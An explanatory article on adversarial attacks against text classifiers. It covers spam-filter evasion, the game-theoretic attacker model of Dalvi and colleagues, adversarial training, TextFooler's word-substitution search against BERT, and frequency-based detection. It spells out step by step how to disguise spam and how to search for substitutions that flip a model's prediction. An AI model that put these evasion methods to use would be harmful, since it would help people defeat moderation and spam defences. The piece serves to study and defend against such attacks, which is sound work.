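# Why attackers on text models choose the changes they do, and how defenders train against them

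## Text attacks, adversarial training and the idea of a rational attacker

A text attack is a deliberate change to a text that makes a language system misread it. The system may be a spam filter, an abuse-moderation tool, or a chatbot that ought to refuse certain requests. The attacker may be a person or a program. In adversarial training, a common defence, the defender alters texts the way an attacker might and trains the model to handle them correctly. Much of the early work concerned email. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the defender each have something to gain. Later work, including work on language models that train against each other, often keeps the assumption that attackers choose their changes, and that someone who knows an attacker's goals and abilities has some hope of predicting them.

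### One message, four changes

If a filter blocks the message "Cheap meds online, order today", the spammer can respell a word and send "Cheap m3ds online, order today". A filter that counts whole words now counts "m3ds" instead of "meds", and "m3ds" may never have appeared in its training data. A human reader still understands the message at once, but may trust the sender a little less.

Replacing words with synonyms gives "Affordable medicine online, order today", which makes the same offer in blander words. "Affordable" and "medicine" also appear in honest mail from pharmacies and doctors, so they count less heavily against the message than the words they replace.

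The spammer can also leave every suspicious word in place and add harmless ones, as in "Cheap meds online, order today. Thursday meeting minutes." The added words give the filter evidence that the message is legitimate, alongside the evidence that it is spam, while the reader ignores the odd ending. Dalvi and colleagues report that spammers used this trick against early filters and also broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation.

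Finally, the spammer can rewrite the whole message as "Why pay the pharmacy's price? We post the same tablets to your door." This shares no word with the original, so whatever the filter learned about "cheap" and "meds" no longer applies. The reader still understands that somebody is selling cut-price medicine, but the pitch has changed, and writing it took the spammer some effort.

*Adversarial Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, sorts such perturbations by size into changes to characters, words and sentences. Changes of every size must leave the right answer the same. If the spammer altered the message to "We do not sell meds", a filter that let it through would be correct. Programs that generate attacks break this condition quite easily. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), gives an example in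 which a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second describes a man with a device near his mouth. The attack program changed "mouth" to "car", and the model switched from "follows" to "neutral". Neutral is the right answer for the new sentence, so it is hard to call the switch an error.

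### From words to a score

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into classes, here spam and honest mail. The simplest kind to follow is a naive Bayes filter. For each word it compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in honest mail, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{honest})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{honest})}$$

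The left side is the log-odds that message *x* is spam. The first term on the right is the log-odds before looking at the words, which is zero if spam and honest mail are equally common. Each word *x_i* then adds a term that is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in honest mail. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class, which is false but allows the terms for each word to be added together.

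Some invented numbers show what the four changes do. Suppose "meds" has a share of 2.5, meaning that it is about 12 times as common in spam as in honest mail. Suppose also that the filter stops any message that scores above 2.5, which corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 that the message is spam. The defender sets the threshold well above zero because losing an honest message usually does more harm than letting one piece of spam through.

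| Version | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | cheap 1.0, meds 2.5, online 0.5, order 0.5, today 0 | 4.5 |
| Respelling | as above, but m3ds 0 | 2.0 |
| Synonyms | affordable 0.6, medicine 0.8, online 0.5, order 0.5, today 0 | 2.4 |
| Added words | original 4.5, Thursday −0.8, meeting −1.2, minutes −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Full rewrite | pharmacy's 0.9, price 0.4, tablets 0.4, other words about 0 | 1.7 |

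All four altered versions get through. The sum doesn't depend on word order, so three office words added at the end work as well as a coherent sentence about a meeting would.

Newer classifiers are neural networks that start from word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or part of a word. The network learns the embeddings during training, and words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "meds" and "medicine", tend to end up with similar ones. Later layers combine the embeddings, taking neighbouring words and their order into account, and the last layer produces a score for each class. Swapping in a synonym may therefore help the spammer less than it does against a filter that counts words. Respelling can still mislead the classifier, since it may split "m3ds" into fragments whose embeddings have little to do with medicine. A word's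 contribution to the score is no longer fixed, because it depends on the rest of the message.

### When the attacker acts and what the attacker can see

In all four changes, the spammer alters only the message, after the filter has been built. This is usually called evasion. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which the model learns. For example, a spammer might send masses of junk full of ordinary office words so that the next version of the filter treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into a message to trigger the error. Evasion is the main concern here because it involves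 choosing particular words to get past a particular model.

How well an attacker can choose changes depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. That means having the table of shares for the filter above, or being able to compute the gradient for a neural network. The gradient measures how the model's loss (a number for how wrong its answer is) would respond to a tiny change in each number of each embedding. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient by slightly brightening one pixel and darkening another. Zhang and colleagues point out that text doesn't allow such small steps, because no word lies partway between "meds" and "medicine". Their white-box method instead uses the gradient to rank whole words. A substitute ranks higher if moving from the old word's embedding to the new one's goes roughly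 in the direction the gradient indicates.

A black-box attacker can only send texts to the model and observe its outputs. If the model returns a score, the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how the score changes. If it returns only a decision, finding a good change takes more tests, because each test gives only a yes or a no. For example, a spammer can open an account with the email provider, send drafts to it, and check which ones reach the inbox. An attacker may also build a substitute model, attack that with full access, and hope that the same changes work on the real one. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and might know its design but not its parameters.

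Few real spammers have white-box access. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. White-box attacks are still worth studying, mainly because they test a defence against the worst case, as NIST points out.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss on the training texts small. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside this procedure:

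$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in P(x_i)} L(\theta;\, x',\, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x_i* for a training text, *y_i* for its correct class, *L* for the loss, and *P(x_i)* for the set of permitted versions of the text, including the unaltered one. The goal is to find the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible when each training text is replaced by the permitted version with the largest loss.

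In practice the defender alternates between searching for attacks and training the model. A search program looks for the most damaging version of each text while the model is held fixed. The defender then updates the model on those versions, keeping the correct labels, and repeats the search against the new model. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler method with only one round. They generate altered texts against a finished model, mix them into the training set and train again from scratch.

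For text, the maximum is nearly always approximated because a message has too many possible versions to try them all. A 20-word message with ten permitted substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

The set *P* contains most of what the defender assumes about the attacker. If it contains only synonyms, the formula gives no reason to expect protection against "m3ds". The formula lets the attacker make any change in the set without penalty and no others, whereas a real spammer loses a few more readers with each further change. The formula also alters honest messages so that the filter stops them, an error that no spammer profits from. Whether these simplifications matter depends partly on what attackers want, which the formula leaves out and game theory includes.

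### Attacker and defender as players

Utility is a number for how much a player gains from an outcome. Suppose a delivered message is worth 5 units to the spammer and a blocked one nothing, and each respelled word lowers the spammer's utility by 1 unit because it puts some readers off. The provider's utility falls with every piece of spam delivered and falls further with every legitimate message lost.

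A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. For a spammer who can only respell words, the best response to the filter in the table is to respell only "meds", which gains 4 units. Respelling "cheap" instead would leave the score at 3.5, so the spammer would lose 1 unit without getting the message delivered.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argue in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that spam filtering is not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A fraudster wants money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of the provider's goal of catching spam without losing legitimate mail. The adversarial-training formula, however, assumes a zero-sum attacker, whose only aim is to increase the defender's loss. In their view, preparing for such an attacker is often too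 pessimistic and can leave the defender with a worse filter than necessary.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the spam case, the provider could not improve the filter given the mail that spammers send, and the spammers could not improve their mail given the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies games like this in which the two players' losses need not be exact opposites. A provider should be careful about relying on an equilibrium, because, as Brückner and Scheffer note, the guarantee no longer holds if the attacker plays a different strategy, if there is more than one equilibrium, or if the attacker could examine the filter before writing.

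In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move first, and the other, the follower, sees that move before responding. A provider that releases a filter is the leader, and a spammer who tests drafts against it is the follower.

The adversarial-training formula already has this order of play, since the defender sets the model first and the attacker then alters the text in response. Brückner and Scheffer also write the leader's problem as a minimum over a maximum, but their maximum covers only the follower's best responses. If several are equally good for the follower, the leader prepares for the most harmful of them. The defender can then ignore a damaging change that would cost the spammer more than it brings in, but has to be roughly right about the spammer's utility.

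### Rationalizing an attack

To work out a best response, one needs to know three things about the attacker. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, define an attacker by exactly these: knowledge, capability and objective. Knowledge is what the attacker believes about the model, which may be wrong. Capability is the set of changes the attacker can make; a spammer can edit spam but not other people's honest mail. Objective is what the attacker tries to gain, and costs belong here too. Together the three make up an attacker model, and they give "rationalize" an exact meaning. To rationalize an observed attack is to find a knowledge *K*, a capability *C* and an objective *O* under which the attack was the best choice available:

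$$a \in \arg\max_{a' \in C}\ g_O(f_K,\, x,\, a')$$

This means that no change *a′* the attacker could make to the text *x* would have brought a greater gain than the observed change *a*. Here *O* determines how to measure the gain, and *f_K* is the model as the attacker believes it to be.

A spammer who knows the table of shares and has the utilities above would write "Cheap m3ds online, order today". So would one who knows nothing about shares but believes that the provider blocks a short list of drug words. If the message is "Ch3ap m3ds online, order today" instead, it no longer fits the well-informed spammer, because the extra respelling lowers utility by one unit and brings no benefit, but it does fit a spammer who is unsure of the threshold and wants a margin of safety.

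Rationalizing an attack therefore does not by itself identify the attacker, and Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, different attackers can produce the same attack. It also does not show that the attacker calculated anything. Spammers may well go by rules of thumb and past experience, as Brückner and Scheffer say, and Dalvi and colleagues thought it highly unrealistic to assume that an opponent plays optimally. An attacker model can still predict well if trial and error leads spammers to roughly the same changes as calculation would. Whether it does needs to be tested, and the answer could differ between a spammer with years of practice and somebody typing a disguised request into a chatbot for the first time.

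In language processing, however, "rationale" usually means the words of an input that a model selects as the basis for its prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense.

The two notions are easy to confuse because an attack has two explanations. "M3ds" worked because "meds" had a share of 2.5 in the filter's score and the new string had none. This explanation concerns only the filter, so it would also hold if an honest customer had mistyped the word. The spammer wrote "m3ds" because a message brings in money if it is delivered and people can still read it, which nobody could learn by inspecting the filter. A false belief about the filter and a wish to sell medicine can fully explain a respelling even when the filter never counted the original word, so that nothing in the filter explains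 the choice.

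## Utility and cost: why an attacker changes some words and stops

A spammer stops short of making a message look entirely honest because every change risks weakening the sales pitch. Dalvi and colleagues built their model of the attacker around this cost. Their spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and makes those changes only if delivery is worth more than they cost. A defender who knows this can work out the same changes and watch for the resulting messages.

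### What each side gains and loses

The game starts with a table of utilities for each player. Dalvi and colleagues used these values in their experiments:

| Outcome | Defender's utility | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Honest message delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Honest message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The defender has three possible penalties for blocking honest mail because they ran every experiment three times, once with each.

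The general model also includes a cost to the defender for each feature the classifier measures. In counter-terrorism, learning another fact about a person can take staff and expensive equipment. Checking an email for another word takes almost no computation, so the spam experiments don't test this part of the model.

The defender's utilities determine how likely a message must be to be spam before the filter should block it. Let *p* be that probability. With a penalty of 10 for blocking honest mail, blocking the message has an expected utility of *p* − 10(1 − *p*), and delivering it has an expected utility of −*p* + (1 − *p*). Blocking is better when 2*p* > 11(1 − *p*), which requires odds above 5.5 to 1, or a probability above about 85%. In log-odds, the threshold is ln 5.5, or about 1.7. A penalty of 100 raises it to about 3.9 and a penalty of 1,000 to about 6.2, so the more the defender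 worries about losing honest mail, the less the spammer has to lower a message's score to get it delivered.

Dalvi and colleagues define the gap as the amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the threshold. If the gap is negative, the spammer changes nothing because the message already gets through, but if it is positive, the spammer has to lower the log-odds by at least that amount.

### The cheapest disguise

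Every change the spammer could make has a cost and a drop. The drop is the word's share of the log-odds before the change minus its share afterwards. (When the spammer adds a word, the share before the change is that of the word's absence, because the filter records for every word in its vocabulary whether the message contains it.) Both costs and drops add up across changes, so the spammer's problem is an integer program, a minimisation in which each variable has to be a whole number:

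$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{v} W_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{v} \Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_{v}\delta_{i,v} \le 1, \quad \delta_{i,v}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here δ is 1 if the spammer changes feature *i* of the message to the value *v*, and 0 otherwise. *W* is the cost of that change and Δ is the drop it produces. The first condition requires the drops together to close the gap, and the second allows each feature at most one new value. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage.

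The spammer then compares the cost of this camouflage with the gain from delivery, which is 20 in the table above. If the cost is lower, the spammer sends the camouflaged message. Otherwise, the spammer sends the original and the filter blocks it.

Take an invented message with log-odds of 3.6 that contains the words "free" and "winner". With the threshold at 1.7, the gap is 1.9. Suppose the spammer has four options:

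| Change | Drop in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "free" | 1.6 | 3 |
| Replace "winner" | 2.2 | 4 |
| Add "seminar" | 1.1 | 1 |
| Add "syntax" | 0.9 | 1 |

Replacing "winner" would be enough by itself to bring the score below the threshold, at a cost of 4. Adding "seminar" and "syntax" has a cost of only 2 and lowers the log-odds by 2.0 to 1.6, just below the threshold. No combination with a lower cost is enough. So the spammer adds these two words and keeps both suspicious ones, even though replacing "winner" would lower the score more than any other single change. The spammer stops there because further changes would add cost without any benefit.

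If a delivered message is worth 20, this disguise, which costs 2, leaves the spammer with 18. If few readers buy anything any more and delivery is worth only 1.5, the disguise costs more than it gains, so the spammer sends the original. Adding "seminar" alone would cost only 1, but it would leave the score at 2.5, and the filter would still block the message. The model therefore predicts either a full disguise or none, with a sudden switch when the gain falls below the cost.

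### Why finding it is a knapsack problem

In the knapsack problem, a hiker chooses among items with different weights and values to get the most valuable load the bag can hold. The spammer faces a version of this problem in which the drops must reach a required total at the lowest possible cost. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. With 50 possible changes, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to check.

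Making the changes with the largest drop per unit of cost first does not always give the lowest total cost. It does in the example, where the message scores 3.6. If the message had scored 3.8, the gap would be 2.1, and adding "seminar" and "syntax" would not quite close it. A spammer who had added both and then replaced "winner", the next best change, would reach a total cost of 6. Replacing "winner" alone would close the gap at a cost of 4.

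Dynamic programming avoids this mistake by solving small versions of the problem and reusing the answers. The attacker first rounds all log-odds to steps of, say, a tenth, so that the gap of 1.9 becomes 19 steps. Let *F*(*i*, *w*) be the lowest cost of closing a gap of *w* steps using only the first *i* options. Then

$$F(i,w)=\min\{\,F(i-1,\,w),\;\; c_i+F(i-1,\,w-d_i)\,\}$$

where *c_i* is the cost of option *i* and *d_i* its drop in steps. The first term is the best the attacker can do without option *i*. The second pays for option *i* and closes whatever gap remains with the earlier options. *F* is zero once no gap remains, and infinite if a gap remains but no options do.

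If "syntax" is the last option considered in the example, the attacker compares the lowest cost with and without it. Without it, closing the 19-step gap costs at least 4. Including it costs 1 and leaves 10 steps, which "seminar" closes for another 1, so the minimum cost is 2. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of steps in the gap times the number of options, so it stays manageable unless the steps are very small. Rounding is the only source of error, and the attacker can reduce it as much as they like by using smaller steps.

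The attacker can often skip the search. In the example, no change lowers the log-odds by more than 1.1 per unit of cost. A spammer with a budget of 1.5 can therefore lower them by at most 1.65, which is less than the gap, so no disguise within that budget will work. Dalvi and colleagues use this test to discard hopeless messages early.

### The defender's reply

A defender who knows the spammer's rule can run it backwards. Honest senders don't disguise their mail, so the probability of receiving a particular text from one of them stays the same. What changes is the probability of receiving it from a spammer:

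$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

*A*(*x*) is the message that the spammer sends when the original is *x*. The sum covers every original that the spammer would have turned into the observed message *x′*, including *x′* itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. The defender replaces the old probability with this one and applies the same threshold as before. Unlike the plain naive Bayes filter, the resulting filter accounts for the attacker's changes.

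To continue the invented example, suppose that "seminar" and "syntax" each occur in 1% of undisguised spam and in between 2% and 3% of honest mail. The plain filter puts the odds that the disguised message is spam at about 5 to 1 and lets it through. But undisguised spam rarely contains both words. The same spam with neither word is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times as common, and each version with just one of them is 99 times as common. The spammer would turn all three versions into the observed message, because the cheapest change is to add whichever words are missing. A spammer is therefore 9,801 + 99 + 99 + 1 = 10,000 times as likely to send the observed message as the plain filter calculates. This raises the odds to about 50,000 to 1, and the informed filter blocks the message.

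A real filter can't try every possible original, so Dalvi and colleagues used a shortcut. If *x′* is the lowest-cost disguise of some original, undoing any one of the changes must push the score back over the threshold, because otherwise that change wasn't needed. The defender can therefore undo one change at a time, keep the versions for which *x′* is the lowest-cost disguise, and add up their probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the contribution from disguised originals, and Dalvi and colleagues report that it worked well in practice. In the example, this bound alone gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

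The probabilities on the right of the formula come from training data, which Dalvi and colleagues assume no spammer has tampered with. This assumption is a little optimistic for spam from a real archive, because the senders may have been trying to get past an earlier filter.

### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. They trained the plain filter on part of the data, used a program to simulate the spammer on the rest, and compared the plain filter with the informed one. The program had three sets of options, described below.

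In one scenario it could only add words, at a cost of 1 each. With a gain of 20, it could afford up to 20 of them. In another it also added words but paid 0.1 per character, so it could afford 200 characters. In the synonym scenario it could replace any word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, again at a cost of 1. With a penalty of 10 for blocking honest mail, the errors were as follows:

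| Filter and attack | Spam missed, of 481 | Honest mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Plain, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Informed, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Plain, words priced by length | 477 | 2 |
| Informed, words priced by length | 94 | 0 |
| Plain, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Informed, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the plain filter. The informed filter missed only 93, about as many as the plain filter had missed before the attack, so those misses don't show that some disguises worked particularly well. Higher penalties gave the same pattern. With a penalty of 1,000, the plain filter missed 165 spam messages before the attack and all 481 when words were added, while the informed filter missed 164.

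Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack. Each word has only a few synonyms, and for 73 messages no set of replacements within the attacker's limit got past the plain filter. But the informed filter also recovered less, and it still missed 164 messages. Part of the difference may come from how the filter represents text. In the synonym scenario it counts how often each word occurs instead of only checking whether it is present, so the baseline of 94 may not be quite the right comparison.

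Ling-Spam may also make adding words look more effective than it would be elsewhere. Its honest mail is all about linguistics, so technical terms from that field are very strong evidence that a message is honest. A more varied mailbox might have no words that are such strong evidence. Dalvi and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 honest messages about conferences and jobs. There the attacks pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the informed filter still caught a large share of the spam.

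### What the recovery depends on

All of these spammers were programs that followed the model exactly, and the informed filter used the same model to anticipate them. The experiment shows how much a correct attacker model helps a filter, but not whether real spammers behave as the model predicts. The model assumes that both sides know the costs, that the spammer finds the best disguise and believes the filter is a plain one, and that the defender knows all of this.

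Dalvi and colleagues chose the costs rather than measuring them. Counting changed words is a common choice. The usual reason, given in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), is that heavily modified spam conveys its message less well. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, similarly describe the cost as a lower response rate. This seems right for a rewritten sales pitch but is less convincing for twenty stray words at the bottom of an email, which a reader may never reach.

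Counting changed words can also overstate the attacker's cost because a spammer can often swap one word for another, such as "money" for "cash", or change a couple of letters. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, compared a cost based on the number of changed features with one that allows for such substitutes, using simulated letter substitutions in emails from the company Enron. Attacks cost much less when substitutes were taken into account. A defender who only counts changes will therefore expect spammers to give up on messages that are still worth disguising. A moderate error of this kind would probably have made little difference to the Ling-Spam result, because with a gain of 20 and a cost of 1 per word, every message was worth disguising anyway. The error matters much more when the gain is close to the cost, as with the spammer who earns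 1.5 per message.

The defender can also manage without exact knowledge of the spammer. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed utilities and beliefs with probability distributions. Their filter simulates many slightly different spammers and weights each possible original message by how often those spammers would have turned it into the observed one. On Ling-Spam, with an attacker who could add up to two words, the plain filter missed all the spam and their filter missed 5.7%. In tests on another collection, they also varied what the attacker believed about the filter. A filter built on one fixed set of beliefs lost accuracy as the attacker's real beliefs moved away from it, while their filter's accuracy stayed above 87%. The defender's guesses were still centred on the truth in these tests, so the results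 suggest that the filter works when those guesses are roughly right, but give little evidence of how it would perform if they were badly wrong.

The assumption that spammers optimise also makes the informed filter deliver some undisguised spam. A spammer could have disguised the invented message, with its original score of 3.6, at a cost of 2 and gained 20, so according to the model no spammer would ever send it unaltered. Its probability under spam is therefore zero, and the informed filter delivers it. The same reasoning explains why the informed filter blocked fewer honest messages in the table. As Dalvi and colleagues observe, spam rarely arrives unaltered in their game, so an unaltered message that looks like spam is probably honest. This did no harm in the experiment, because every simulated spammer who needed a disguise used one if it cost less than it gained. But the filter would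 have delivered the same spam from someone who didn't bother to disguise it.

A spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use might leave a message unchanged. Biggio, Fumera and Roli give an example in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, in which the attacker faces one of two equally likely filters. Getting past the filter is worth 5. One disguise costs 3 and works against only one of the filters, so its expected value is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Another costs 6 and works against both, so its value is 5 − 6 = −1. The attacker does best to change nothing, although the first disguise would have gained 2 against the filter it beats. Real spammers usually have to learn about a filter by sending it messages, as Lowd and Meek emphasise, so this kind of uncertainty must be common.

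The defender can easily fix this flaw by running both filters and blocking any message that either one blocks. In the added-words test, the only legitimate messages lost would have been the two that the plain filter already blocked.

The assumption that the spammer thinks the filter is a plain one is harder to drop, and the near-complete recovery on Ling-Spam depends on it most. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that Dalvi and colleagues model only the first two moves, in which the spammer responds to the plain filter and the defender responds to that attack, so the spammer never responds to the informed filter. Kantarcioglu and colleagues make the same criticism. Dalvi and colleagues also ran a repeated version of the game, but their spammer still treated each new filter as a naive Bayes model.

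The defender's reply in the invented example relies on spammers never making a change they don't need, and a better-informed spammer would exploit that. Suppose the spammer adds "seminar" and "syntax" as before and also replaces "free", which lowers the score to 0. Undoing any one of the three changes would leave the score at 1.6 or lower, still below the threshold, so with only these four options the message isn't the lowest-cost disguise of any original. The informed filter therefore has no disguised original to add to the sum, gives the message the same score as the plain filter would, and delivers it. The three changes cost the spammer 5 instead of 2, which still leaves a net gain of 15.

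## What in a model makes particular words worth changing

The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game could look up how much each word contributed to the filter's score. A neural network has no table of such contributions, so a black-box attack program has to send it altered texts and see how the answers change. The words the program changes are evidence about the model, but they also depend on the program's search method, and it is easy to mistake the search's influence for the model's, or the reverse.

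### One search, step by step

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that later studies often use as a benchmark. It needs only the model's prediction and the probability that goes with it. To find out how much a word matters, TextFooler deletes it and measures the change:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here *F_Y*(*X*) is the probability the model gives the original class *Y* for the text *X*, and *X*∖*w* is that text without the word *w*. If deleting *w* changes the prediction, the program adds the rise in the new class's probability to the score. It then ranks the words, leaving out function words such as "the" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

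TextFooler starts with the word at the top of the ranking and looks up as many as 50 words with similar embeddings. It keeps those with the same part of speech and tries each in the sentence. A separate model compares each new sentence with the old one, and TextFooler rejects substitutes that make the two too different. If any remaining substitutes change the prediction, it picks the one among them that is closest in meaning and stops. If none do, it keeps the substitute that lowers the original class's probability most and moves on to the next word.

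One of the texts Jin and colleagues attacked was a short film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The model correctly classified it as negative. Some invented probabilities show how the search might have gone:

| Word deleted | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94% | – |
| contrived | 71% | 23 points |
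| estranged | 77% | 17 points |
| situations | 84% | 10 points |
| totally | 88% | 6 points |
| any other word | 91% or more | 3 points or less |

The program first tries to replace "contrived". Suppose "artificial" lowers the probability of "negative" to 85% and "engineered" lowers it to 74%. Neither changes the prediction, so the program keeps "engineered". It skips "estranged" because it finds no acceptable substitute. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers the probability to 58%. For "totally", both "altogether" and "fully" would lower it below 50%, and the program picks "fully" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if "altogether" would lower the probability further. The result is the review that Jin and colleagues actually report, with characters in "impossibly engineered circumstances" who are "fully estranged from reality", which the model classified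 as positive.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further as a classifier. On film reviews of about 20 words, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 16.7% of the words changed and an average of 166 queries per review. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed, but the attack took an average of 1,134 queries per review. That many queries would be a burden for a spammer who has to send a test email for each one. These results are for models of that time, but the method is still in use. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) rank words in much the same way in *destroR* to attack classifiers for Bangla.

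### Greedy and combinatorial search

TextFooler searches greedily, choosing a substitute for one word at a time and never revising earlier choices. In a naive Bayes filter, this can waste effort, as the knapsack example showed, but the drops in score from separate changes still add up. In a neural network, two substitutes that each have almost no effect alone may change the prediction together, and a greedy search can easily miss the pair.

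A combinatorial search evaluates whole sets of changes. A genetic algorithm, for instance, keeps a population of altered reviews, combines the most damaging ones, makes further random changes and repeats. It still tries only a small fraction of the possible sets.

It isn't clear that the extra search effort makes an attack more effective. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an earlier genetic attack on IMDB reviews. The genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% of them and changed 14.7% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% and changed 5.1%. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports more mixed results for attacks on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. A greedy attack called PWWS lowered accuracy slightly more than the genetic attack on long reviews (to 41.0%, against 47.7%), but the genetic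 attack lowered it more on single sentences (to 40.8%, against 57.4%). Perhaps a long review gives a greedy search enough words to try. But the attacks also drew their substitutes from different sources, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search method.

### Words that carry much of the score

The simplest explanation for an attack's success is that the model's answer depends on a few words. Jin and colleagues tested this by having their program pick words at random instead of by rank, while still changing the same share of each text and choosing substitutes the same way.

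| Accuracy of BERT | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Random words changed | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Highest-ranked words changed | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

The last two rows differ only in how positions were chosen, so the gap between them is good evidence that some positions matter far more than others. It doesn't explain why one substitute works better than another in the same position, such as why "engineered" should have a larger effect than "artificial".

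### Rare substitutes

A substitution may work because the new word is rare. If "smart" appears thousands of times in the training data and "impertinent" hardly ever does, the model has little chance to learn what "impertinent" implies about a film. Mozes and colleagues checked this with four attacks on 2,000 IMDb reviews and 1,821 shorter sentences about films. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and their substitutes about 80 times. Substitutes were rarer on average for every attack, model and dataset.

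They turned this into a detector. It replaces every word below a frequency threshold with its most common near-synonym and runs the classifier again. If the probability of the predicted class falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text as altered. In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed both words back and RoBERTa returned to 99.9% positive, a large enough shift for the detector to flag the text.

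Mozes and colleagues report an F1 of up to 91.4% for detecting altered texts aimed at RoBERTa. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that were altered and the share of altered texts that were flagged. The 91.4% comes from a simple attack that they had also used to tune the frequency threshold. On the same reviews, F1 was 82.3% against PWWS and 85.4% against the genetic attack. On the shorter sentences, it was 74.2% and 67.7%, respectively.

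All these tests used equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, which makes a detector that also flags 9.3% of unaltered reviews look better than it would if altered texts were rare. If only 1 in 100 incoming texts were altered, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms, even at the 92% detection rate behind the best result.

Word rarity is more useful for detecting an attack than for explaining why it works. Mozes and colleagues tested two simple attacks that both pick words at random. One replaces each word with a random synonym, while the other tries all the synonyms and uses the most damaging. The second attack cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb to 41.5%, while the first left it at 87.3%. If rarity caused the damage, the second attack should have used rarer words, but its substitutes typically occurred about 37 times in the training data, against about 30 for the first. Common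 words mostly have rarer synonyms, so almost any substitution introduces a rarer word, whether or not it fools the model.

Mozes and colleagues also tried allowing only substitutes as frequent as the original word, and the attacks became much weaker. They note that this rule also left fewer candidates, so the result doesn't settle the question either.

### Words tied to a label by accident

A word can also matter because it happened to occur mostly with one label in the training data. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short word sequences that produce the same error when added to any text, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and uses the model's gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, to find better words for each position. Because a trigger has to work on every text, it can't depend on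 the details of any one text.

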